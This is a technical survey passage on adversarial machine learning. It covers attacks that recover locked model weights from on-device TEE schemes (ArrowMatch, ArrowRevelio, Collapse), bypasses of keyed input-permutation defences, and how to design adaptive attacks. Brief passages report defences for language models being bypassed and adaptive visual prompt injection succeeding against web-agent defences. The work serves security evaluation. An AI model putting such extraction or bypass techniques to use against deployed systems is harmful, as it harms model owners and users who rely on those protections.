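Suppose the public version of the two-unit network has weights (2, −1) and (1, 1), and fine-tuning changes them to (2.1, −0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). The developer then halves the first unit's weights, triples the second's, swaps the units, and releases (2.7, 3.3) and (1.05, −0.45). The first released vector has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with (1, 1) and 0.22 with (2, −1). The second has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with (2, −1) and 0.37 with (1, 1), so either vector is enough to reveal the swap.

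The attack, ArrowMatch, makes this comparison for every pair of released and public vectors. For 768 units that means about 590,000 comparisons, so it doesn't have to search the 10^1884 possible orderings. It then estimates the lengths from the public weights and corrects them by training briefly on labelled data amounting to less than 1% of the original training set.

Wang and colleagues tested it on five locking schemes. In the models they analysed, it recovered at least 99.98% of the order. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy in two of their tests, an image task with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and a task of telling positive from negative film reviews (SST-2):

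| What the attacker works from | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | BERT-Base, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected weights | 92.76% | 91.86% |
| TransLinkGuard, with ArrowMatch | 89.89% | 91.74% |
| ShadowNet, with ArrowMatch | 89.50% | 91.40% |
| ShadowNet, locked weights used as they are | 1.22% | 50.92% |
| No private weights (whole model in the TEE) | 44.08% | 55.28% |

The locks stop an attacker who tries to train directly from the locked weights, which is the test earlier papers often relied on, but they add almost no protection against one who compares directions. One of the five schemes, TSQP, trains the private model to be less similar to its checkpoint, but doing this enough to help would reduce accuracy too much. ArrowMatch still produced a copy with 86.77% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

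ArrowMatch needs the right checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues accept that lightweight locks may be adequate for a model trained from scratch. But the attack on prepared masks does not need a checkpoint, so a scheme that uses such masks would still be exposed.

### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

Wang and colleagues proposed a lock that also hides direction. ArrowCloak combines the layer's own weight vectors into a secret vector v and releases, in a secret order,

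pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

in place of each wᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. The TEE can undo this cheaply. If the GPU returns yᵢ for unit i, then

wᵢ · x = [yᵢ − qᵢ(v · x)] / pᵢ.

The product v · x takes n multiplications and is the same for every unit, so the TEE calculates it only once per input. On a test machine, the 1.5-billion-parameter language model GPT2-XL took 23.3 seconds per input inside the TEE, 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak and 6.0 seconds with ShadowNet.

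The mask raised the average cosine distance between released vectors and their public originals to about 0.90, nearly the distance between random vectors. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch's copies were on average only 1.10 times as accurate as those made without private weights. But the protection was uneven. On the review task with BERT-Base, the copy reached 73.51%, compared with 55.28% for the fully shielded model.

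They also argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning With Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. The problem is to solve a system of linear equations in which every equation contains a small random error. ArrowCloak's equations can take a similar form, with the changes made by fine-tuning as the errors.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this argument runs in the wrong direction. Writing ArrowCloak as a Learning With Errors problem shows at most that someone who could solve Learning With Errors could break ArrowCloak. A security proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning With Errors. ArrowCloak's equations also lack the independent random values that the hard version of the problem requires.

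A flawed proof doesn't mean that a scheme is breakable, but Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness. ArrowCloak moves each vector by a different amount, but always along the same line, v. An attacker who finds v can discard that dimension and recover the vectors' original directions in the other 767.

Finding v is easy because the masks are large and all lie along it, so the released vectors vary much more in that direction than in any other. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix, located it to within 0.032° in every layer of the three models they measured. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, then has three steps left:

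1. Remove the component along v from both the released and the public vectors.
2. Match the two sets by direction, using each vector exactly once.
3. Fit pᵢ and the size of the mask for each vector, and reverse them.

The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the correspondences on six combinations of model and task. The three copied classifiers matched the originals' predictions on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. A copied model for outlining polyps in medical images reached 98.35% agreement. Pictures from the two copied image generators had structural similarity scores of 0.85 (emoji) and 0.61 (jewellery), where 1 is an exact match. In sample pictures, the emoji copy kept the main subject but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds. ArrowRevelio used no queries or labelled data, and took under 12 seconds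 on BERT-Base.

This attack also needed the public checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues ran it with a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained separately, it matched only 0.09% of the vectors, and the copy's accuracy on the review task was 51.83%, close to guessing.

### More mask directions

An obvious repair is to use several mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base with the review task, where each vector has 768 dimensions. The last column gives the arithmetic that the TEE needs to remove the masks, as a share of what it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself:

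| Mask directions | Correspondences recovered | Agreement with the original | TEE arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the attacker still learns almost the entire permutation, because the remaining 256 dimensions are enough to identify each vector. But the copy is useless, since its agreement is close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. In the other 512 dimensions, the attacker can't separate the weights from the mask. The fitting step in effect fills in those dimensions from the public checkpoint, so the copy loses most of what fine-tuning changed. Hiding the order of the weights is evidently a separate problem from hiding their values, and a permutation helps only with the order.

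Protection at 512 directions also takes as much arithmetic as doing the multiplications in the TEE, which removes the reason for using a GPU. The agreement figures may overstate the protection, because this attacker did no further training. An attacker with a little labelled data could fine-tune the partial copy, as ArrowMatch does, and might recover some of what was missing.

### Combining the locks

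In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, asked whether any combination of the existing methods would be secure. They reduced seven schemes, including TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, to four operations: permuting the vectors, rescaling them, adding a mask to a small share of the weights, and adding a mask with few directions. They proved that any efficient sequence of these operations is equivalent to

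(W + S + L) D Π,

where S is the sparse mask, L the mask with few directions, D the rescaling and Π the permutation. For example, two permutations in a row are just another permutation. A developer who stacks up more of the same operations therefore never gets beyond this form.

None of the four operations fully hides the directions of the original vectors. S leaves most entries unchanged, and L leaves most dimensions unchanged. The paper's attack, Collapse, exploits both weaknesses. Many of these systems also change their keys regularly as a precaution, which gives the attacker several versions of the same weights under different masks. By comparing at least four versions, Collapse can separate the constant weights from the changing masks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make these schemes weaker. ArrowRevelio needs only one version to break ArrowCloak.

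Tests of Collapse covered four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used no more than 1% of the training data for the final fine-tuning. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, its copies reached 90.33% accuracy against ArrowCloak and 89.97% against all four operations together. An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 91.11%, and one with no private weights reached 62.51%.

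Two other schemes do not fit the four-operation form. ShadowNet's mask has no such limit on its directions, but the system reveals some information about the mask to the GPU. GroupCover mixes whole groups of vectors, which hides directions better but requires much more computation in the TEE. It also chooses the groups by how close the vectors are to one another, so the public checkpoint may help an attacker guess the groups.

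Zhou and colleagues then added two operations. One makes each released vector a mixture of a few original vectors (two in their experiments), and the other mixes the inputs in a similar way. With these additions, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.23%, no better than an attacker could manage without the private weights. The total running time was about the same as ArrowCloak's.

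They tested this extension only against the existing version of Collapse, which assumes that each released vector comes from a single original. They acknowledge this and do not claim that the extension is secure in general. ArrowCloak had looked nearly as strong against ArrowMatch, the attack it was designed to stop, but failed a year later against an attack designed to break it. An adaptive attack on the extension would presumably start by exploiting the small number of vectors in each mixture.

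### What recovered weights mean for evasion

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse are attacks on a model's secrecy. The results above measure how accurate the recovered copy is, or how often it gives the same answer as the original. They do not measure robust accuracy or how many adversarial examples computed on the copy would fool the original.

High agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee similar gradients. A network trained only to imitate the target's answers could agree with it on most test images and still be a mediocre surrogate. But the copies that ArrowRevelio makes from a single-direction mask contain nearly the same weights as the target, so an attacker using one should come much closer to white-box results than to the 45% transfer rate between two separately trained ResNet-50 networks. With 512 mask directions, the copy contains a blend of public and private weights, and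 its value as a surrogate is much harder to predict from its agreement with the target.

Even perfect protection of the parameters would leave some attacks possible. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim of these systems as reducing white-box attackers to black-box ones who see only labels. They checked 24 popular Android apps that run models on the device, and all 24 returned only the label. An attacker could still use a label-only method such as HopSkipJump. Because the queries run on the attacker's own device, no server can detect them, and only a query limit enforced by the TEE or the app itself would stop the attack.

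## When a secret permutation is applied to the input

A defender can also keep the order of the pixels secret, rather than the order of the weights. The defender picks a random permutation, rearranges every training image with it, and trains the classifier on the results. The system then applies the same permutation to each submitted image before classifying it. The permutation is the secret key, and the attacker may know everything else. The key stays the same for every query instead of being redrawn at random.

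### Shuffling pixels by a key

In *PPD*, Jafarnia-Jahromi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2018) shuffled all the pixels of an image at once. A 784-pixel MNIST digit has 784! possible orderings, more than 10^1500, so an attacker can't realistically guess the right one. But they found that shuffling alone was not enough, because adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network also greatly reduced the accuracy of a network trained on shuffled digits. The white pixels of a digit matter to the classifier wherever they end up, so an attacker can reduce its accuracy by turning them grey, without knowing the permutation.

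Their permutation phase defence therefore adds a second step, a Fourier transform, which describes the shuffled image as a sum of waves. The network receives only the phase of each wave (its offset), which depends on which pixels are neighbours. An ensemble of ten such networks classified about 98% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, but only 48% of CIFAR-10 images. When only small changes to the image were allowed, attacks computed with the wrong permutation hardly lowered accuracy. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues had no effective way to test the defence against an attacker who has the network's parameters, and called its security against one an "untested claim".

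AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, kept more of the picture intact by shuffling only within small blocks:

1. Cut the image into square blocks of M × M pixels.
2. Flatten each block into a list of 3M² colour values.
3. Use the key to generate one random permutation of that length, and reorder every list with it.
4. Fold each list back into a block, and return the block to its original place.
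5. Train or fine-tune the classifier on the shuffled images, and apply steps 1 to 4 to every input it later receives.

With 4 × 4 blocks, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 91.84%, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary network and 65.16% for an earlier defence that shuffled whole images. PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on only 3.30% of images. On ImageNet, the shuffle lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and PGD succeeded on 5.69% of images.

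The attacker in these tests had the weights and the algorithm, but ran the attack with a wrong key. AprilPyone and Kiya also tried EOT, averaging the gradient over 30 guessed keys, and reported that the defence still worked. But EOT is poorly suited to this defence, because the developer drew the key only once, before training, and the trained weights depend on it. The weights therefore give the attacker evidence about the key, which averaging over guesses ignores.

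### The same permutation in the first weight matrix

A vision transformer also starts by cutting the image into blocks, which it calls patches. It flattens each patch into a list p, typically of 768 values, and multiplies the list by an embedding matrix E. If the defender's blocks coincide with the patches, the network receives Pp instead of p, where P is the permutation written as a matrix. Its transpose Pᵀ reverses the shuffle, so

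(E Pᵀ)(P p) = E p.

A developer who reorders the columns of E to match the key therefore gets a network that gives the same outputs on shuffled images as the original gave on plain ones. By the same equation, if fine-tuning on shuffled images produces a first matrix W, an ordinary transformer with WP in its place gives the same outputs on plain images, and so has the same adversarial examples. Shuffling also leaves the L0, L2 and L∞ sizes of a perturbation unchanged. Any protection therefore depends on the attacker not knowing which column of W belongs to which pixel, much as with the locked weights in the previous section.

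In the two-unit network, suppose the key swaps the two inputs. The matching network is

g(u) = ReLU(2u₂ − u₁) − ReLU(u₁ + u₂),

and the system computes g(x₂, x₁), which equals f(x). An attacker who has the weights of g but feeds it the unswapped point (1.0, 0.4) gets a score of −1.4 and a gradient of (−1, −1). To lower the score, this attacker raises both inputs and reaches (1.1, 0.5), where the real system's score is 0.1 and the label is still "+". With the key, the attacker would have moved to (0.9, 0.5) and flipped it.

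The equivalence is exact only if the first layer processes each block separately. The ResNets that AprilPyone and Kiya used have small filters that cross block edges, so reordering their weights can't fully undo the shuffle. This may be why larger blocks reduced accuracy so much, to 76.22% on CIFAR-10 with 16 × 16 blocks.

### Encrypted vision transformers

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, fine-tuned a public vision transformer on images shuffled within its 16 × 16 patches. They call the result an encrypted model. They also built ensembles of four such networks, each with its own key. The system shuffles the input with all four keys and averages the outputs, either of all four networks or of a random three or four. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly with a budget of 8/255:

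| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| One keyed transformer | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Four keyed, average of all | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Four keyed, random three or four | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 | 76.29 |

The table lists each network as "Source & Target Model", and Iijima and colleagues define the source as the model used to design the adversarial examples. The gradients for the Auto-PGD column therefore came from the defended networks' own weights, not from a surrogate. The attacker did not have the keys, because a separate test of leaked keys gives the same 98.22% for the random ensemble when no key has leaked. Iijima and colleagues don't say whether the attacker left the images unshuffled or used guessed keys.

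Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the single keyed network's accuracy to 0.43%, while a gradient attack left it at 93.78%. A gradient-free attack succeeding where a gradient attack fails is a standard symptom of gradient masking. Square Attack doesn't need the key because it queries the finished system, which applies the key to every candidate image.

The random choice of outputs, not the keys, hinders Square Attack, since four keyed networks without that random choice kept only 1.54%. An attacker may be able to get around this protection by repeating each query and averaging the scores, if the query limit allows it. The average over many random selections is the average of all four networks, so the attacker is in effect attacking the version that kept 1.54%. AutoAttack's standard Square Attack does not average repeated queries.

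Leaking all the keys removes nearly all of the protection against gradient-based attacks. Accuracy under Auto-PGD was 95.65% with one leaked key, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. A year earlier, Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble*, with attack success rates of 2.73%, 71.74% and 99.90%. An ensemble can thus withstand the leak of one key, which a single keyed network can't.

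Iijima and colleagues compare their 76.29% with the 71.07% of the best entry on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, but the two figures come from different threat models. The RobustBench attacker knows everything about the network. Against an attacker with the same knowledge, the keyed ensemble scores 0.26%.

### Learning a way around the key

An attacker with the weights can do better than guess. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, introduced an attack called parametric bypass approximation, which trains a replacement for the secret transformation:

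1. Take the defended classifier f and freeze its weights θ.
2. Put a small trainable layer h, with parameters ψ, where the secret transformation used to be.
3. Train h on ordinary labelled images until the frozen classifier labels them correctly:

minimise over ψ the average of L(f(h(x, ψ), θ), y).

4. Run PGD or any other attack on the combined model, which no longer contains a secret.
5. Submit the resulting images to the real system.

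The attacker needs the classifier's weights, training data and loss function, but does not need the key or any queries. AprilPyone and Kiya already assumed in their threat model that the attacker has the weights.

For block-wise shuffling, h was a single linear layer that initially returned its input unchanged. A linear layer can represent the shuffle because a permutation is a matrix multiplication. A 4 × 4 block has 48 colour values and so about 10^61 possible orderings, but a matrix acting on one block has only 48 × 48 = 2,304 entries, which gradient descent can adjust all at once.

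The layer doesn't have to match the permutation exactly. In the two-unit example, suppose the trained layer moves 90% of each input into the other's place and leaves 10% where it was. The combined model's gradient at (1.0, 0.4) is then (0.7, −1.7) instead of (1, −2). Both signs still match the true gradient, so a step of 0.1 reaches (0.9, 0.5) and flips the real system's label.

Rusu and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 classifier with block-wise shuffling. The classifier reached 97.03% accuracy without an attack, but the bypass reduced its robust accuracy to 0% for an L∞ budget of 8/255 and for an L2 budget of 0.5. The best ordinary transfer attack, from an adversarially trained network, only reduced robust accuracy to 21% under the L∞ budget and 69% under the L2 budget.

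Iijima and colleagues don't test this attack or cite the paper, although theirs appeared two years later and states that adversarial attacks don't break keyed defences unless the keys leak. Their attacker has the weights and training data that the bypass requires. An attacker would need one layer of 768 × 768 numbers for each key, which is small compared with the transformer, and could then follow the average gradient of the four networks. No published test of this appears to exist, so the outcome is uncertain, but the 0.26% result with leaked keys shows that the adversarial examples exist.

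More recent work on keyed defences still tends to model the attacker as someone who averages over guesses. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which studies a detector with a secret string of bits, assumes an attacker who knows the rest of the system and draws possible strings from a prior distribution. Like the attacker with the 30 guessed keys, this one makes no use of what the trained weights might reveal about the actual secret.

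### A harder transformation to imitate

Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence, LINAC. For each image, the system trains a small network to predict the colour at every pixel position. A secret 64-bit seed determines the network's random initial weights, and training stops before the network can reproduce the image exactly. The system then passes the activations of the network's middle layer to the classifier. This transformation is non-linear and loses some information, so no simple layer can copy it. The defence roughly doubles the computation needed to classify an image, and its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is 93.08%.

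An attacker could still bypass the transformation by putting one convolutional layer in its place, in front of the frozen classifier. The combined model classified 95.35% of unaltered images correctly, more than the real system did, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. But many of the adversarial examples did not transfer to the real system, whose robust accuracy was 35.32% under the L∞ budget and 61.23% under the L2 budget.

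Rusu and colleagues don't claim that LINAC is robust, and their results give good reason for caution because accuracy fell as the attacks improved. Under the L∞ budget, accuracy was 81.91% against transfer attacks from an ordinary network and 37.04% against combined attacks from 23 source models. The bypass lowered it slightly further, to 35%, and a better imitation of the transformation might lower it again. Even with a secret key, 35% is well below the 71% that the best RobustBench model achieved without hiding anything.

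### What a key would have to do

AprilPyone and Kiya claimed in 2020 that an attacker learns nothing useful about the model as long as the key stays secret, and *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) repeats the claim. The comparison with cryptography rests on it. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to be secure when only the key is secret, but having a secret key doesn't by itself make a system secure.

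AprilPyone and Kiya's results show that a defence with more possible keys can be easier to attack, although a large number of keys is a common argument for security. In another version of their defence, the key selects half of the colour values in each block and inverts them, so that v becomes 255 − v. PGD with a wrong key succeeded on 9.62% of images with 2 × 2 blocks, which allow 924 possible selections, and on 98.98% with 16 × 16 blocks, which allow more than 10^229.

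Many different keys can also work equally well. *SpanKey* (2026) describes a system that makes a network work properly only for users with a key, which is built by combining eight secret directions. For an attacker who knew the directions, a single random combination gave 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, as good as a key found by searching, so the protection depended on keeping the directions secret. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) is more careful about what a large number of possible keys implies. Its defence against attacks on stored parameters uses secret permutations, with over 10^89 possibilities for a layer of 64 channels, but it claims only to increase the work an attacker must do.

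With a good cipher, a nearly correct key also works no better than a wrong one. With LINAC, 100,000 random keys gave an average accuracy of about 30% and a maximum of 57%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. An attacker can improve on this partial success step by step. The bypass exploits the same property in the block shuffle, since a partly correct layer produces partly correct labels, and gradient descent can then improve the layer.

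Cryptographers expect a cipher to withstand an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted. The equivalent for a classifier is query access, and Square Attack, which needs only queries, defeats a single keyed transformer. AprilPyone and Kiya themselves require the secret to be easy to replace and impossible to extract. But replacing it means retraining the model, and the bypass extracts something equally useful to the attacker.

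A stronger basis would be a proof that finding adversarial examples without the key is as hard as a problem cryptographers already trust to be hard. Rusu and colleagues cite 2020 theoretical work by Garg and colleagues, which argues that robust learning could rely on computational hardness in this way. Nobody had yet built a classifier of this kind for a practical task such as recognising images.

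### The defenders' reply

MaungMaung (the AprilPyone of the earlier paper), Echizen and Kiya accepted that adaptive attacks can bypass block-wise shuffling, and responded by hiding more of the model. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), the developer fine-tunes only the first and last layers of a public ImageNet network on shuffled images, and keeps both layers secret along with the key. The attacker still has the layers in between, but no longer has a complete classifier to freeze, so the bypass doesn't work in its original form.

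The defended network classified 71.98% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 80.15% for the public one. Attacks computed on the public network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 64.74%, and attacks computed on a copy fine-tuned with a guessed key lowered it to 70.65%. In a version that picks one of five secret pairs of layers for each query, an attacker who prepared similar pairs and used EOT succeeded on 8.46% of images with one pair, 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. The rate was still rising at five, and MaungMaung and colleagues ask for further adaptive tests. They imagine the model deployed behind a public interface, but all these attacks rely on transfer, and none involves querying the defended model.

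Hiding the first layer also makes the permutation redundant as a secret. This network processes 7 × 7 patches separately, and the shuffle uses blocks of the same size, so applying a permutation P and then a hidden matrix W is equivalent to applying a single hidden matrix WP to plain images. The attacker would lack the first-layer matrix even if the developer had not shuffled the images. Shuffling could still help if it leads fine-tuning to a less familiar solution, making attacks transfer less well. To test this, the developer could privately retrain the same two layers on plain images and compare the results.

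A second reply, *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), has the more modest goal of limiting an attack to one device. Each device gets its own key and its own fine-tuned copy of a public transformer. An attacker who extracts the model from one phone could break that phone's classifier, but the same adversarial examples should not work on other phones. The best version reached 83.40% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, about 1.7 points below the unprotected model. The fully fine-tuned copies also resisted adversarial examples made using a copy with a guessed key, which were even less effective than those made using the public network.

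In this design the weights of the other devices are also secret, so the defence depends on adversarial examples transferring poorly between separately fine-tuned models. An attacker who guesses one key gets one surrogate, but could also fine-tune many copies with different keys and attack their average, as in the ensemble attacks on retrained models.

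## Which threat model a defence should be tested under

Giving each phone its own key protects other phones after a leak, but not the phone whose weights leaked. This defence could pass or fail a test depending on which phone's weights the attacker has. Some researchers want every defence tested against an attacker with full knowledge, while others want the test to use an attacker who resembles someone who might really attack the system.

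### The case for full knowledge

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues set out the standard argument for white-box tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They follow Kerckhoffs's principle and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker has only query access. Parameters are not much safer, since people leak them and extract them from phone apps.

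A full-knowledge test also covers weaker attackers, because someone who has the parameters can always ignore them. Every attack open to the weaker attacker is open to the stronger one too, so

accuracy under the best full-knowledge attack ≤ accuracy under the best restricted attack.

A model that keeps 60% accuracy against the best white-box attack therefore keeps at least 60% against any attacker with less knowledge and the same budget. But this holds only for the best attack, and a tester may run a much weaker one. For example, the single keyed transformer in the previous section resisted a gradient attack but not Square Attack.

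*RobustBlack* (2024) illustrates how well robustness to white-box attacks can carry over to black-box ones. LGV, which samples many versions of a surrogate model, succeeded 90.11% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.33% of the time on a robust one. The nine black-box attacks with results for the robust model each succeeded at most 3.56% of the time.

White-box results are also easier to compare, because if two papers use the same data and budget and disclose everything to the attacker, their attackers are the same. Restricted attackers vary much more, a problem Suya and colleagues found in comparisons of black-box attacks.

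Testing a system with full knowledge of it is useful even where nobody is likely to attack it. Suppose the system fails in one out of every billion random conditions. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attack that searches for failures might find it quickly.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against that attacker. They later regretted not making this clear and asked researchers not to cite the work in support of such tests.

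### The case for realistic attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the threat model shared by more than fifty defence papers, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling example.

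Attackers usually have easier methods than a white-box attack. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no machine learning and works in any light. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can evade a copyright filter by cropping or re-filming the picture, because viewers will tolerate the changes. It may also be unrealistic to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A social media site might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, which leaves little opportunity to study its filter.

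A realistic attacker may know less than the one in a white-box test but be free to change more. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry's group had withstood many attempts to break it within its L∞ budget of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, without limit, which left every digit readable. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, needed a median of six queries and no access to the network's parameters.

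An attacker might not have to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier, so its benefit depends on how common other attacks are. If a defence costs d percentage points of ordinary accuracy and gains g points under attack, and all errors are equally bad, it is worth having when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds

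d / (d + g).

A defence that lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 2 points and raises it on attacked inputs by 38 is worthwhile once 5% of inputs are attacks. If a better attack reduces the gain to 2 points, the threshold rises to 50%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model was preferable to an undefended one when at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks.

A defence that only makes attacks harder can still be worth having. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a malware classifier that relies on features that are hard to alter. Attackers can fool it, but many will not find it worth the effort. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory, but accepts that defences against black-box attacks had improved. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences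 against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength, to see whether defences that fail against white-box attackers might still stop weaker ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that modest attack costs should not count as security, because a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in a day is nowhere near as secure as a cipher. They are right about the comparison, but a day on a cluster could still cost a spammer more than the spam would earn. The same expense would not deter someone who needs to break a valuable system only once.

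### Where the two positions part

Much of this disagreement is about whether the defender can replace the hidden item after a leak and whether the attacker can practise offline.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can learn nothing about it from queries. A fresh random draw qualifies if the attacker knows the distribution. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not qualify, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

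Replacing the secret also has to make the attacker's existing knowledge useless. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't achieve this, because a copy the attacker has already recovered still works. Replacing trained parameters or an input key means retraining, and many adversarial examples still fool the retrained network.

Offline practice matters because many defences depend on limiting the number of attempts. Suppose one in a thousand altered messages gets past a spam filter, and the provider closes an account after three failures. An attacker without a copy of the filter has about a 0.3% chance of success per account. An attacker with a copy can test 10,000 messages in private, almost certainly find one that works, and send only that one.

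A model that runs on customers' devices should be tested under a white-box attack, because users can practise attacks on it and the developer can't recall it. For a model that stays on a server, a restricted test with a realistic query limit is also informative, provided the developer reports what would happen after a leak. The restricted attacker should still know how the defence works. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave attackers each defence's mechanism and rules but not its weights, and the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

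### Designing an adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the tester designs after the defender has fully specified the defence, limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester has to adapt the attack again. Athalye and colleagues compare testing the final defence to measuring a model's accuracy on test data, which also comes after all the design decisions.

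By 2020 most defence papers included an adaptive attack, but often a poor one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had faced adaptive attacks in the original papers. They got past all 13 with existing techniques. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Read the paper and the code, and work out why existing attacks might fail.
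2. Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing, if it is possible to differentiate through it.
3. If the defence has many parts, find the one or two it depends on and target those.
4. Choose a loss that always rises as the attack gets closer to success.
5. Start with plain gradient descent, and add complexity or try a gradient-free method only if it fails.
6. Use each failure to form a new hypothesis, and repeat.

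The fourth step is easy to get wrong. One defence gave each class its own detector and chose the class whose detector scored highest. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which left the predicted class unchanged. Tramèr's group targeted each wrong class in turn and lowered the scores of the other classes, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

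k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, needed a different gradient. Changing the input by less than 0.1% can switch units on or off and make the loss jump, so the exact gradient is useful only over a tiny distance. The original paper claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Tramèr's group averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the input at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16%.

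The attack used two million gradients per image. It resembles EOT, but averages over nearby inputs because the network has no random component. The result for the adversarially trained network also shows that a second defence can do harm, since adversarial training works better without k-Winners-Take-All.

EOT fails if it averages the wrong objective. Another defence added random noise to each input and rejected the input if its logits shifted in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce adversarial examples with abnormally high confidence, while the Carlini-Wagner attack produces ones abnormally close to the decision boundary, and the detector could recognise both. The original paper, whose tests included PGD with EOT, claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr's group instead made the logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. When they applied EOT to this objective, the attack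 always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a model appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker. This is impossible if both attacks are the best available, so it means that the tester has not found the best attack. Most of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend look for some version of this problem, and the first two also detect gradient masking:

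- *Query attacks should not beat gradient attacks.* The tester should compare them image by image, because similar averages can hide many images on which only the query attack succeeds. This check is less informative for randomised models.
- *Success should reach 100% as the budget grows.* A graph of success against budget should keep rising until it gets there.
- *Doubling the number of steps should change nothing.* If it does, the attack has not converged. The same applies to restarts and random draws, and the tests of DRIFT failed this check.
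- *An attack on a randomised model should succeed when the tester fixes the draw.* If it fails, something other than the randomness is probably blocking it.
- *The same code should break an undefended model.* A new attack should also break defences that other researchers have already broken.

An unexpectedly large gap between an attack's success rates with two different losses can reveal a programming error. In one of the 13 papers, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with a margin loss, whereas the usual difference is a few percentage points. Tramèr's group inspected the code and found that PGD used the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign, so the steps were tiny wherever the model was confident. The defence used the same code to estimate an input's distance from the decision boundary, so the error probably weakened the defence too.

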